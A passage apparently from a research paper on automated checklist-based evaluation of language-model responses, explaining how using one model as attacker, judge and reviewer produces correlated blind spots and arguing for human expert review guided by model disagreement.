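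The automatic methods rely on a reviewer, a quality judge or a comparison between responses for this recognition. More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a certain fault 30% of the time, all three miss it in 2.7% of cases when their misses are independent, but in 30% when they always miss it together. RubricArmor uses the same language model for its attacker, quality judge, repair agent and reviewer, so they are likely to miss the same faults. If the model treats an incorrect drug dose as correct, it won't use that dose to attack a checklist, and it won't object when another response recommends it.

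A reviewer can also mistake a valid alternative for a fault, and the new checklist item then penalizes good answers. RubricArmor was less accurate than ordinary checklists on one set of difficult chat prompts when the attacker only described defects and nobody verified them.

*Rubricon* recommends that human experts always review and improve generated checklists. Experts can't read every response to every prompt, but they can use disagreement between models to decide where to look. In the spreadsheet study, most of the solvers sometimes agreed on an answer that differed from the reference solution. Often the reference was wrong, but sometimes all three models had made the same mistake, and only someone who understood the workbook could tell whether the reference or the models were wrong.
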